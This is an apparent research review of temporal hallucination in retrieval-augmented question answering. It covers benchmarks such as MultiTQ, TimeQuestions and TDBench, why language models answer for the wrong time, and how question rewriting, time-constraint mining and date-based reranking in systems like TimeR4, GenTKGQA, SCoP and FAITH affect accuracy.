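# Temporal hallucination in retrieval-augmented question answering, and how far rewriting and reranking reduce it

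## The problem, the terms and the test sets

In retrieval-augmented question answering, a program looks up stored documents or facts related to a question and gives them to a language model, which uses them to write an answer instead of relying on memory alone. Many stored facts are true only at certain times, and a common failure, which researchers call temporal hallucination, is an answer that was true at a different time from the one the question asks about. Some systems try to prevent this by working out which date a question depends on, adding that date to the question, and ranking the stored facts by date as well as by topic.

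The best-known of these systems is TimeR4. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *TimeR4*, explain the problem with this question: "After the Danish Ministry, who was the first to visit Iraq?" Their fact store holds these visits:

| Visitor | Date of visit to Iraq |
|---|---|
| Evan Bayh | 2016-01-04 |
| Danish Ministry | 2016-01-05 |
| Jack Straw | 2016-01-06 |
| Obama | 2016-01-07 and 2016-01-09 |

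To answer, a reader finds the ministry's visit (5 January), discards every visit up to and including that day, and takes the earliest one left, which is Jack Straw's. The language model in the example answers Evan Bayh. Bayh's visit is the earliest in the store, so the answer fits "first to visit Iraq" but not "after the Danish Ministry". The model has used a real record from the wrong time rather than inventing one. Obama would be wrong for a different reason, because both of his visits come after the ministry's but neither is the first after it.

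When Qian and colleagues replace the ministry with the date ("After 2016-01-05..."), the model in the example answers Straw. The example illustrates the problem but doesn't measure it. The event data behind their main test set covers 2005–2015, and the dates in the example fall just outside that range.

### Two meanings of temporal hallucination

The Bayh answer breaks the question's time constraint, which is what Qian and colleagues mean by temporal hallucination. Syed, Silaghi and colleagues (2026), in *Chronofy*, use the term for a different mistake, in which "plausible but obsolete facts" get into the answer. In their example, a patient has two potassium readings on file, 4.1 mEq/L from yesterday and 3.2 from six months ago, and a doctor asks about the current risk of an irregular heartbeat. A system that searches by meaning alone may give both readings equal weight, or even prefer the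 old one if its wording is closer to the question.

These two problems are easy to confuse, but they need different fixes. A rule that always prefers the newest fact would pick the right potassium reading but would wrongly pick Obama on the Iraq question.

A wrong-time answer can also be too recent. Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *TiMoE*, worry about models that answer with knowledge from after the date of the question. They built a 10,000-question test that labels the alternative answers as past, future or irrelevant, so they could count each kind of error. *Evaluating Temporal Consistency in Multi-Turn Language Models* (2026) found that, in conversations over several turns, models often gave a present-day fact where a historical one belonged, even when the correct historical answers were available to them.

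Some authors use one label for all temporal errors. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) has a category called "temporal disorientation" for outdated, anachronistic and temporally incorrect facts, and reports that it accounts for 12% of identified hallucinations. Its example is a model asserting that Haruki Murakami won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2016. Murakami has never won the prize, so the claim is false for any year, which suggests the category is fairly loose.

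A temporal hallucination, defined broadly enough to cover both main uses of the term, is an answer stated as fact that does not hold for the time the question asks about. This includes an outdated answer to a question about the present, because such a question implicitly asks what is true now. The Bayh answer also counts, although one could fairly object that it is a reasoning mistake and that "hallucination" should mean invention. The term is already established, and the answer misleads anyone who relies on it, whatever it is called.

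### Answering from retrieved facts

Retrieval-augmented systems differ a lot in detail, but most go through the same steps in the same order.

The first step is embedding, in which an encoder, usually a small language model, turns each stored fact into a vector (a long list of numbers). Texts with similar meanings should get similar vectors. Qian and colleagues write each fact as a short text and encode it with Sentence-BERT, an off-the-shelf encoder. The system can encode all the stored facts once, then encode each question when it arrives.

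Next comes the similarity search. The component that does it, the retriever, compares the question's vector *q* with each fact's vector *f*, usually by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*q*, *f*) = (*q* · *f*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*f*‖)

The value is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and falls as they diverge. The retriever keeps only the facts with the highest values, perhaps 15 of them.

A reranker then reorders or filters this short list by something the similarity score captures badly, in this case the date. Finally, a language model called the generator reads the question and the remaining facts and writes the answer. A generator is "frozen" if nobody has trained it further for the task.

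Errors in earlier steps affect later ones. If the search misses Straw's visit, reranking the other visits can't recover it. Even if the search finds both Straw and Bayh, a later step still has to choose between them. Syed and colleagues criticize ordinary systems for treating every retrieved fact as equally valid whatever its date. This is a problem for the Iraq question because all the visits match its topic about equally well.

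### Dated facts and time constraints

A time-stamped fact is a statement stored with its date or period of validity, often in the form (subject, relation, object, time). A temporal knowledge graph is a database of such facts that links entities to one another. Some facts are events with a single date, such as (Jack Straw, visit, Iraq, 2016-01-06). Others are states with a start and an end, such as (Franklin D Roosevelt, position held, President of USA, [1933, 1945]), an example from *TwiRGCN* (Sharma, Saxena and colleagues, 2022). A system can compare an event's date directly with the question's date, but for a state it has to check whether the question's date falls within the period.

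A question's time constraint specifies when the answer must hold. *Temporal Knowledge Graph Question Answering* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) divides it into a time expression ("1996", "the Paris Olympics") and a signal word ("in", "after", "during"). Changing the time expression can change the answer. For example, the answer to "Who held the UFC strawweight title?" is Carla Esparza for 2022 and Weili Zhang for 2024.

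An explicit question states its date, while an implicit question refers to an event, called the anchor event, whose date has to be found. *It's High Time*, a survey of temporal question answering over text (Piryani, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025), gives the example "Who was Prime Minister of the UK when the Berlin Wall fell?" A question can contain a year and still be implicit. Su and colleagues count "2024 Paris Olympics" as implicit because a reader needs outside knowledge to find the event's start and end dates.

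Su and colleagues also write the constraint types as conditions on dates. The answer's period runs from *a*₁ to *a*₂ and the constraint's from *c*₁ to *c*₂. If a period is a single point in time, its start and end are equal.

| Type | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Before | *a*₂ ≤ *c*₁ | Who was the US President before Obama? |
| After | *a*₁ ≥ *c*₂ | Who investigated China after 22 July 2015? |
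| Equal | *a*₁ = *c*₁ and *a*₂ = *c*₂ | Who visited Iraq on 6 January 2016? |
| During | *c*₁ ≤ *a*₁ and *a*₂ ≤ *c*₂ | Who visited Iraq in January 2016? |
| First, last | sort by date, take the earliest or latest | In which month did Benny Gantz first visit China? |

Their full list also covers overlapping periods and periods that share a start or an end.

The "or equal to" in the first two rows is right for some questions and wrong for others. George W. Bush's term ended in 2009 and Obama's began in 2009, so with dates stored by year, "before Obama" includes Bush only if equal dates count. With single-day events, counting equal dates causes errors. The Danish Ministry's visit on 5 January would satisfy "after 5 January", so the ministry would be counted as the first visitor after its own visit. The Iraq question therefore needs a strict inequality.

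Everyday wording also leaves constraints unstated. A question about the president "before Obama" usually means the *last* president before Obama, which is two constraints, because "before Obama" alone fits George Washington as well as Bush. The word "in" covers several conditions. "In January 2016" refers to events within a month, while "Who was president in 2012?" refers to a period that contains the year. Test-set builders often label both "equal".

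When a question combines temporal constraints, the order in which a system applies them matters. To answer the Iraq question, a system must apply "after" and then "first". If it picks the first visitor before applying the date limit, it wrongly answers Bayh. Questions that need several temporal operations are called multi-step questions.

TimeR4 takes its name from its four stages: retrieve, rewrite, retrieve, rerank. On the Iraq question, the first retrieval finds the anchor event, the ministry's visit on 5 January. A language model then rewrites the question with that date in place of the ministry, which turns an implicit question into an explicit one. Together, these two stages perform constraint mining, which means working out the constraint before searching for the answer. The second retrieval searches with the rewritten question, using an encoder that Qian and colleagues trained to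 take dates into account. The reranker moves visits on the wrong side of 5 January to the bottom of the list, and a generator writes the answer from the facts at the top. Qian and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo for the rewriting and LLaMA2-Chat-7B, trained further for the task, as the generator. Both are much less capable than the models of late 2026.

### The test sets

Three of the usual test sets draw on temporal knowledge graphs. Saxena, Chakrabarti and Talukdar introduced CronQuestions in *Question Answering Over Temporal Knowledge Graphs* (2021). It has 410,000 questions on facts from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia, and was 340 times the size of the only earlier set they knew of. *TKG-Thinker* (2026) divides the questions into simple ones, which require looking up an entity or a time, and complex ones, which involve before/after, first/last or a "time-join"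 between facts.

A program generated the questions in CronQuestions, and the process left shortcuts in them. Sharma and colleagues point to spurious correlations that let models score above 90% overall and 99% in some categories. Su and colleagues illustrate another weakness with the question "What's the first award Carlo Taverna got?" The graph holds only one fact about Taverna, so a system can ignore "first" and still answer correctly. Other researchers made a harder version by removing such questions, along with the simple ones and those with fewer than five relevant facts. TempoQR, a 2021 system that scored above 90% on the original version, scores 79.2% on the harder one. Some of that drop must come from losing the easy questions, but a high score on CronQuestions is still weak evidence that a system takes dates into account. Qian and colleagues left CronQuestions out of their experiments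 for this reason.

MultiTQ is the most important test set for TimeR4. It has about 500,000 questions on ICEWS, a collection of political events taken from news reports and dated to the day. The questions refer to days, months or years. According to *CoSTA* (2026), MultiTQ excludes questions that a system could answer without using the time constraint, which directly addresses the Taverna problem.

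Its test portion has 54,584 questions:

| MultiTQ group | Question type | Test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Single-step | Equal | 17,311 |
| Single-step | Before/After | 11,073 |
| Single-step | First/Last | 10,480 |
| Multi-step | Equal Multi (such as "first in 2015") | 3,207 |
| Multi-step | After First | 6,266 |
| Multi-step | Before Last | 6,247 |

That makes 38,864 single-step and 15,720 multi-step questions (MultiTQ labels the latter "multiple"). Since 71% are single-step, a system can score respectably overall while doing badly on multi-step questions like the Iraq one, which is of the After First type. Su and colleagues also warn that most question sets in this field come from templates and vary little in wording or in kinds of event.

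TimeQuestions is smaller, and its questions are closer to how people write. Its makers took questions involving time from eight existing question sets and matched them to Wikidata. The download page of the Max Planck Institute for Informatics lists 9,708 training, 3,236 development and 3,237 test questions, or 16,181 in all. Qian and colleagues report only 6,970 training questions, and Sharma and colleagues used a version with about 7,000. The test set is the same size in all of these versions, so the scores are probably comparable, though the systems may have been trained on different amounts of data.

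The four categories in TimeQuestions overlap. "Explicit" and "implicit" describe how the question expresses its time. "Temporal" means that the answer is itself a date, such as the year Sam Elliott and Katharine Ross married. "Ordinal" covers questions about position in a series, such as the third Twilight book. Only 292 of the 3,237 test questions (9%) count as implicit, so the set is a limited test of rewriting. Qian and colleagues also point out that language models have probably seen much of Wikidata in training. A right answer may therefore come from memory rather than retrieval.

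TimeQA and SituatedQA use text instead of a graph. Piryani and colleagues count 41,200 questions in TimeQA and 12,200 in SituatedQA, both based on Wikipedia. A program generated the TimeQA questions, which cover the years 1367 to 2018, while crowdworkers wrote the SituatedQA questions. Text is harder for a date-based reranker because a passage has no separate time field to compare. One paragraph may mention five dates, and an article's publication date can be decades later than the events in it.

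The usual score on the graph-based sets is Hits@1, the share of questions whose first answer matches a reference answer. It is simple and allows comparison between systems, but it treats all misses alike, so naming Bayh counts the same as naming someone who never went to Iraq. It can also mark a correct answer wrong, as when Qian and colleagues describe models that answered "May" where the reference was "2012-05". A higher Hits@1 might mean fewer temporal hallucinations, better topic matching or tidier formatting. To tell these apart, researchers have to label the wrong answers by time, as Faro and colleagues did, or remove one stage of the system and see which questions it starts to get wrong.

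## Why language models answer for the wrong time

Some wrong-time answers come from the language model itself, before any search. When asked who runs a company and given no documents, a model may name a former chief executive for either of two reasons. The company may have appointed the current one after the model's training data ended. Or the data may contain both names, and the model produces the former executive's.

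*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) calls a fact "drifted" when the correct answer at the model's cutoff (the date its training data ends) differs from the correct answer today. Rewording the question can't help much with a drifted fact, because the model has probably never seen the new answer. But if the training data includes the newer answer, adding a date to the question might be enough to make the model give it.

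### Several answers from different years

Training text spans decades, and much of it doesn't specify when its claims hold. A 2012 article calls Obama the president and a 2022 article calls Biden the president, and training rewards the model for predicting the next word correctly in both. The model therefore learns several answers to "Who is the president?", each correct for some year.

*Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) measured how badly models mix up these years. The researchers built 20,148 questions from Wikipedia tables, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023, and scored each model against the correct answers for every year. The score, F1, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference. Llama 2, a Meta model with training data up to September 2022, did best against the answers for 2019.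 Its largest version scored only 17.2 against the answers for 2022, but 55.9 when the researchers compared each answer with whichever year fitted it best.

The score of 55.9 is slightly inflated because the average test question had about 17 different right answers over the period, and a wrong answer can share words with one of them by chance. But chance is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 39 points, so many of the answers were probably right for another year.

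Zhao and colleagues then tried to make the model answer for a chosen year, which they call temporal alignment. In one version they added "as of year 2022, the answer is" to each question, along with five example questions whose answers were correct for 2022. In another they fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on 5,000 questions that didn't mention dates, paired with 2022 answers.

| Llama 2 70B | F1 on 2022 answers | F1 on 2021 answers | F1 on the best-fitting year |
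|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 17.2 | 19.8 | 55.9 |
| Prompted for 2022 | 27.4 | 23.9 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tuned for 2022 | 27.9 | 23.7 | 55.4 |

The fine-tuning seems to have brought out facts the model had already learned. The gain was no larger on test questions that resembled the training questions, and fine-tuning on answers from random years didn't generally shift the model's answers towards the present. The prompting result matters more for a system that rewrites questions. Adding a date and a few examples to the prompt, without retrieval, raised the 2022 score by more than half. The score was still low, and the examples may account for some of the gain.

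Language models sometimes give an older answer even when a newer one is also in their training data, and the usual explanation is that the older answer appears there more often. People go on writing about an event for years, so at the cutoff there is less text about the last few months than there eventually will be. Zhao and colleagues suspect this is why Llama 2 was easier to align to 2019 than to 2022. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) offers a similar explanation for its results on French trivia questions. Models did best on historical and timeless facts and worse on facts from the 2000s to the 2020s, although several larger models lost less. Both papers offer the explanation only as a possibility. Testing it would require counting how often each answer appears in the training data and checking whether models give the more common one.

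Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) propose the same hypothesis in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* and also test it only indirectly, but they measured how often models favor the older answer. From Wikidata they took 8,746 cases between 2010 and 2024 in which one person replaced another as head of state, head of government, chief executive, chairperson or head coach. Four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters assigned the former holder's name a higher probability than the successor's in 53% to 54% of cases.

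That is close to chance, and in many of these cases the models may have barely known either name. Hossain and colleagues therefore excluded every record for which a model gave the newer name a very low probability even when the question included a date. This left only 28% of the records for the smallest model. Of the remaining records, between 4% and 10%, depending on the model, showed a clear conflict, meaning that the former holder was the more probable answer until a date was added to the question, which made the new holder more probable.

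A short date prefix recovered the newer name in 61% to 81% of these conflict cases. The researchers had selected the cases partly for their response to a date, so this figure does not show how often a date would fix outdated answers in general. The models preferred the former holder in more than half of all records, but clear conflicts were much rarer, so a date probably leaves most of these preferences unchanged, at least in models this small. Hossain and colleagues also tried to predict from a model's internal state which questions would show a conflict, but their detector did little better than chance. A system therefore has no reliable way to add dates only where they would help.

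Models give the older answer far more often when they have to produce the name themselves. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) had models complete sentences about the most recent holder of a title or host of an event, such as the last Summer Olympics. They tested 18 such facts, each phrased three ways. OLMo 2 base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions, gave the answer that was current at their cutoff for 4% of prompts and an older one for 81%.

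Oddly, the same kind of model is quite up to date in its use of verb tense. The researchers gave 13 base models the words "In 2019 there", with the year varied, and looked for the year at which the likely next word changes from "was" to "is" or "will". On average, the change came within ten months of the cutoff. They also tried to change the current year with an instruction in the prompt. When asked directly for the year, the models gave the instructed one for 94.6% of the 351 target years, but their verb tense followed the instruction only 1.7% of the time.

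### Temporal heads

A language model contains many attention heads, small components that pass information from one word to another, and some of them help connect a date to an answer. In *Does Time Have Its Place?*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) traced which heads contributed to the answers to prompts such as "In 1999, [X] was a member of sports team". A few heads, which they call temporal heads, contributed almost every time the fact depended on a year and not at all when it was timeless, such as the color of a fruit's flesh.

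To test what the heads do, the researchers switched them off by setting their output to zero. The table gives the average probability of the right answer, in percent, before and after.

| Model | Heads switched off | Facts that depend on a year | Timeless facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 29.7 → 25.6 | 61.8 → 61.7 |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 1 | 22.4 → 19.8 | 62.7 → 62.6 |
| Phi-3 mini | 1 | 35.4 → 26.0 | 59.8 → 60.6 |

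With its temporal heads turned off, Llama 2 often chose a president from a different year, which this report counts as a temporal hallucination. The researchers also copied a head's output from prompts that produced the right answer for a year and added it to a prompt that had produced the wrong one. In one case this corrected the answer for that year from Vladimir Putin to Dmitry Medvedev.

Despite these drops, the models kept most of their ability to recall dated facts, so other parts of the model must also contribute. Even with every head working, the models gave the right answer for the year a probability of about a third or less.

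The temporal heads also responded to descriptions of a year, such as "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens", but less strongly than to "In 2004". This could be a reason to replace an anchor event with its date, apart from any benefit to the search. Park and colleagues didn't compare accuracy on the two kinds of prompt, so this is a guess.

Stating the wrong date can also mislead a model. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) found that this happened even with facts that models otherwise handled correctly at least 95% of the time. Some of the misleading dates were far from the period when the fact held, and a person who knew the period would rarely be misled by them.

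### Misordering facts that are supplied

If language models answered for the wrong time only because of faulty memory, giving them the right facts would solve the problem. Gao, Qiao and colleagues (2024) tested this on CronQuestions in *Two-stage Generative Question Answering on Temporal Knowledge Graph Using Large Language Models*. Their system, GenTKGQA, selects facts by relation and date, then passes them to a fine-tuned language model. For comparison, they gave the same facts to ChatGPT without further training.

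| System | All questions (Hits@1) | Simple | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, no facts | 15.1% | 16.0% | 14.4% |
| ChatGPT with facts | 75.4% | 98.7% | 57.9% |
| GenTKGQA | 97.8% | 99.9% | 96.2% |

When supplied with facts, ChatGPT answered almost all the simple questions correctly, but it still failed on two in five of the complex ones, which depend on how several facts relate in time.

Missing facts could explain some of those failures, but GenTKGQA scored 96.2% when given the same facts, so they usually contained the answer. The comparison isn't quite fair to ChatGPT, because GenTKGQA had memorized part of the data during training and answered 38.1% of the complex questions correctly without any facts at test time. Even so, the gap is large enough that ChatGPT must often have misread facts that contained the answer.

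One of these questions asks when the footballer Mark Burke was playing his final game. ChatGPT received these facts:

| Club | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Darlington | 1990 | 1990 |
| Wanderers | 1991 | 1994 |
| Luton Town | 1994 | 1994 |
| Port Vale | 1994 | 1995 |

The correct answer is 1995, the latest end date. ChatGPT answered 1994, which is both the latest *start* date and the most common year in the list, so either could have led to the error.

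A second error in the same paper fits the first explanation. The question asks who was a sociétaire (a full member) of the Comédie-Française before Catherine Hiegel. ChatGPT chose Lise Delamare (1951–1967), who had the latest start date on the list, while the reference answer is Yvonne Gaudeau (1950–1986), who had the latest end date. The test set is partly at fault. Delamare left 19 years before Gaudeau, so if Gaudeau counts as "before" Hiegel, Delamare should too, unless "before" means "last before".

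This was a 2024 test of a model that OpenAI has long since replaced, and two examples are weak evidence for any particular explanation. But *SAGE* (2026), which describes a memory system for AI agents, reports the same kind of mistake. In one test, a user asked whether they had installed their thermostat or their router first. The system retrieved both records, which dated the router to January 15 and the thermostat to February 10, but the model answered that the thermostat came first.

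Such cases were a minority of that system's errors. Of its 22 wrong answers to temporal questions, 12 involved missing evidence, 7 were mistakes about durations and 3 were mistakes about order or wording such as "first". For that system, better retrieval would have helped more than better ordering. The balance may differ on datasets like MultiTQ, where almost every multi-step question depends on order.

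GenTKGQA's score suggests that training a model on temporal questions helps, but the improvement may not carry over to other questions. In *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time*, Abbood, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) trained six open models of 3 to 12 billion parameters on sets of temporal questions. Scores on the set used for training rose by 6.8 to 23.1 percentage points. On a different set meant to test the same skill, the change ranged from a loss of 3.2 points to a gain of 1.1.

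Abbood and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the questions in these and several other temporal test sets for the abilities they require. Scores depended more on knowledge than on arithmetic or logic. A high score on a temporal test set may therefore reflect memory of the usual patterns in such facts. TimeR4's results call for the same caution because its generator was also trained for the task.

### Right answers with wrong dates

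A model can name the right person but get the dates wrong, and Hits@1 still counts that answer as correct. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces TDBench, a benchmark built to catch these cases.

TDBench builds questions from a database table whose rows have start and end dates, such as a list of national leaders. The table's designers know which columns determine the answer at any given time. For example, a country and a role determine one name. A program uses this rule to write a database query with a time condition chosen from 13 possible relations between two periods. GPT-4o turns the query into an ordinary question, and running the query on the table gives the correct answer and the dates that justify it.

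One of the resulting questions asks for the president of Brazil whose term ended exactly four months before 1 May 2019. For full marks, a model must name Michel Temer and give 1 January 2019 as the end of his term. Another language model checks the dates in the explanation. Human reviewers found that this checker was right 91.1% of the time and that GPT-4o had worded 91.5% of the questions correctly, so small differences between models' scores mean little.

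Kim and colleagues tested eight models from 2022 to 2024. These are some of the results on current facts from Wikipedia:

| Model | Right answer | Right answer and dates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.9% | 48.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 69.3% | 32.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 47.5% | 22.4% |
| Average of all eight | 56.9% | 35.2% |

The averages differ by 21.7 points, so about 38% of the right answers lacked fully correct dates. GPT-4o had the most right answers, but Llama 3.1 had the most with correct dates. On questions about same-sex marriage laws, checking the dates lowered the average from 83.5% to 40.7%.

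A correct answer may reflect knowledge rather than luck even when the model gets the date wrong. Many people could name the king of Sweden without knowing the year he took the throne. But a model that has learned the name without the dates can't reliably tell whether that name is correct for a different year, which is the ability time-constrained questions test.

In another part of the test, Kim and colleagues gave the models relevant and irrelevant rows from the database. The models did best on "equal" conditions such as "in 2025" and struggled with conditions that had both a start and an end. They also handled start dates better than end dates, which fits the ChatGPT errors about Burke and the Comédie-Française.

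Adding retrieved text did not reliably help. For questions like "Who was the president of the host country during the 1988 Summer Olympics?", Kim and colleagues added Wikipedia passages to the prompt. Four models improved and four got worse. GPT-4o rose from 79.3% to 89.9%, while GPT-4 fell from 67.2% to 35.4%. They found that the search often returned passages on the right topic but from the wrong time. Prompting GPT-4 to reason step by step, without passages, raised its score to 92.4%.

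### Guessing when no answer fits

A model should say that it can't answer when a question has no correct answer or when the system hasn't found the answer. TDBench includes questions with no correct answer, such as which US president ended a term exactly half a year before 20 January 2001. One model answered Bill Clinton, perhaps because his term ended on 20 January 2001, the date in the question.

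When given database rows, the eight models averaged 58% on questions with a single answer and 34% on questions with no answer. GPT-4o recognized 62.4% of the unanswerable questions, GPT-3.5 recognized 17.9%, and Mixtral 8x7B recognized 7.8%.

Further training can make a model decline to answer more often. The OLMo 2 base models that van Adrichem and colleagues tested never declined to name the most recent winner or office-holder, and for 15% of prompts they named someone or something that had never held the title. Versions trained to follow instructions declined 54% of the time, made up a holder only 5% of the time, and gave the current answer more often than the base models did. However, a model that declines to answer half of all questions about recent events isn't much use without retrieval.

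When a search fails, a generator that guesses can produce a wrong answer. Suppose the search for the Iraq question finds Evan Bayh's visit but misses Jack Straw's. A generator that can decline to answer would report that the retrieved passages mention no visit after 5 January, but one that always answers will name Bayh, and the user can't tell that anything was missing.

### Newer models

Most of these results come from models that are small or at least two years old, so they may exaggerate the problem for the best models of late 2026. The clearest evidence that a weakness persists concerns order. *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-6-Luna, a recent OpenAI model, along with DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen models, on the order of events in stories. All four were less accurate when the story told the later event first:

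| Model | Events told in order | Events told in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 54.3% | 41.5% |
| Gemini | 45.0% | 21.4% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 43.6% | 28.2% |
| Qwen | 25.7% | 17.5% |

The test uses a detailed scheme of relations between periods, so a score below 50% isn't necessarily worse than guessing. For every model except Qwen, about three quarters of the wrong answers about reversed events matched the order in which the story told them. The effect of reversal is less clear in the statistical analyses than in the table. One analysis found no significant effect for any model. A second, which the researchers consider better suited to the question, found that accuracy fell when the story and the list of events in the prompt both put the later event first. This drop was significant for three of the models but not for GPT-6-Luna.

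Stories are harder than dated facts in that the model often has to work out when things happened, whereas a list of visits to Iraq gives every date. But retrieved facts are usually ordered by similarity to the question, and a model that relies on the order of presentation could get dated facts wrong too. If so, sorting the same facts by date before they reach the generator might help.

The evidence on memory and guessing is weaker for current models. Hossain and colleagues and van Adrichem and colleagues published in 2026, but they tested for outdated answers only in models with at most 8 billion parameters. The models tested on TDBench are from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4o did better than GPT-3.5 on unanswerable questions, which suggests that guessing can fall a long way between generations, but that result doesn't show how often the leading models of late 2026 still guess.

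## Extracting the time constraint from a question

Constraint mining takes a question and produces a relation, such as "after", and a date or period. Some systems also record whether the answer should be the first or the last match.

| Question | Relation | Date or period | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who visited Iraq in January 2016? | During | 1 to 31 January 2016 | None |
| After the Danish Ministry, who was the first to visit Iraq? | After | 5 January 2016 | First |
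| Who was the US President before Obama? | Before | 2009 | Last (unstated) |

Only the question about January 2016 includes a date. The others refer to an anchor event, so the system must run a small search for that event's date before it can start the main search.

*ChronoQG* (2026) describes three errors that models make with time constraints when they write questions from dated facts: leaving a constraint out, changing it, and adding one that doesn't belong. A model that reads questions can make the same mistakes. In one case, the question should have been about someone who came "after Joan Lerma but before Adela Cortina". The model kept both names but changed the relation, which changed the correct answer. The faulty questions were generally fluent, so the error can't be detected from the wording alone.

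*ChronoSynth* (2026), which also generates questions, includes a step that repairs misread constraints. It can change the direction (before or after), the choice of first or last, whether the start or end of a period counts, and the precision of a date. The repair works because the program already has the correct answers to compare against, which a system answering a user's question lacks.

### Time mining in GenTKGQA

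Gao and colleagues divide the search for facts in GenTKGQA into relation ranking and time mining. GPT-3.5 Turbo does both, with five worked examples in each prompt and no further training. For "Who held the position of president after Obama?", the process goes like this:

1. The model receives the question and a list of relations from the graph, such as "position held", "employer" and "spouse". It picks the most relevant one, "position held".
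2. Using that relation and the names in the question, the system finds the fact about the anchor event: Obama, position held, President, 2009 to 2016.
3. A second prompt gives the model the question, this fact and the question's type, which is "after". The model replies "after 2016". The prompt allows only replies with "before", "after" or "between".
4. The system selects facts that fit both the relation and the dates, and passes up to ten of them to a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, which writes the answer.

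The time-mining prompt already contains the anchor fact and the word "after", so the model only has to choose between that fact's start and end dates. In one worked example, the question is who was governor of Connecticut after Lowell Weicker, who served from 1991 to 1995, and the correct output is "after 1995". CronQuestions also marks the entities in each question. Su and colleagues point out that such annotations make the task much easier, and real users don't supply them.

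Keeping only one relation is another simplification. Gao and colleagues found it worked best on CronQuestions, where a single fact links the entities directly. But "Who was the president when John Lennon was shot?" needs one relation for the presidency and another for the shooting, and a single relation may not cover both.

To see how much the choice of facts matters, Gao and colleagues removed or replaced the retrieved facts (the "subgraph"):

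| Version of GenTKGQA | All questions (Hits@1) | Simple | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 97.8% | 99.9% | 96.2% |
| Random facts about the same entities | 76.6% | 97.0% | 61.3% |
| Facts in training, none in use | 47.5% | 60.1% | 38.1% |
| No facts in training or use | 11.9% | 9.0% | 14.0% |

Selecting facts with relation ranking and time mining scored 21 points higher than selecting them at random. This doesn't show how much time mining contributes, because the random version drops both steps. A random fact about Obama could be useless because it has the wrong relation, such as his marriage, or the wrong time, such as an office he held in another decade. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have to keep relation ranking and pick at random among facts with the right relation, but they report no such test.

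Nearly all the loss fell on the complex questions, which fits the idea that dates matter. But complex questions also tend to need several facts at once, so a random selection is more likely to miss one even if dates don't matter.

*SCoP* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of time constraints more cleanly. Its system, also called SCoP, uses a language model to write each constraint as a structured record, then filters the facts with ordinary code. The researchers switched off only the time constraints and kept the steps that identify events and match names to the graph. With Qwen2.5-14B as the language model, Hits@1 fell from 82.5% to 44.9% on MultiTQ and from 76.1% to 54.1% on TimelineCronQ-R, a dataset whose facts have start and end dates.

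Even this test removes both the reading of the constraint and the filtering that depends on it. But relation matching stays the same, so the drop comes from the handling of time. The drop is probably so large on MultiTQ because filtering reduced the average question's matches from 437 facts to about five. Without a constraint, the generator has little chance of receiving the right facts.

The result also depends on how well the model reads the question. On a sample of 5,000 MultiTQ questions, SCoP answered 64.8% of the multi-step ones correctly with Qwen2.5-14B, 76.7% with DeepSeek-V3, 77.8% with Gemini 3 Flash, and 82.2% with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the four. In each case the same model also writes the final answer, so these differences don't come from constraint mining alone, but a newer model evidently isn't always better at this task.

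### Intermediate questions in FAITH

GenTKGQA can find an anchor date only if the graph contains a suitable fact. *Faithful Temporal Question Answering over Heterogeneous Sources* (Jia, Christmann and Weikum, 2024) presents a more general system, FAITH, which turns the hidden constraint into an intermediate question and answers that first. It searches Wikidata along with Wikipedia's text, tables and infoboxes.

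One example from the FAITH paper is "Queen's record company when recording Bohemian Rhapsody?" BART, a small fine-tuned language model, generates the intermediate question "when Queen recording Bohemian Rhapsody" and labels the expected answer as a period. FAITH therefore makes two versions of this question, one for the start date and one for the end date, and runs each through the whole pipeline. The answers are August 1975 and September 1975. FAITH then returns to the original question, removes evidence that doesn't overlap with those months, and searches the rest for a record company.

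FAITH uses the top-ranked answer to each intermediate question as the date, so if that answer is wrong, the filter may delete the evidence the system needs.

Test sets with many varied implicit questions were scarce, so Jia and colleagues built one called TIQ, with 10,000 questions. They joined pairs of dated facts with a word such as "during" and had a language model, InstructGPT, reword the result. One of the eight examples in their rewording prompt turns "during" into "after", which is the wrong-constraint error from *ChronoQG*. Some TIQ questions may therefore not match their reference answers. The table gives the share of correct first answers on the development sets, the questions set aside for tuning:

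| Version of FAITH | TIQ | TimeQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 49.7% | 53.8% |
| Without intermediate questions | 46.7% | 55.9% |
| Without the date filter | 44.3% | 57.3% |

The intermediate questions raised the score by three points on TIQ, where every question is implicit, but lowered it by two on TimeQuestions. That drop means about 70 fewer correct answers overall, which is odd because the development set has fewer than 300 implicit questions. Either the system did very badly on those, or it also produced intermediate questions for some questions that didn't need them. Jia and colleagues don't explain the loss.

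Similarly, the date filter helps on TIQ and hurts on TimeQuestions. It had removed the correct answer in 22% of FAITH's failures on TIQ and 26% on TimeQuestions. A wrong constraint or a missing date in the evidence could cause this.

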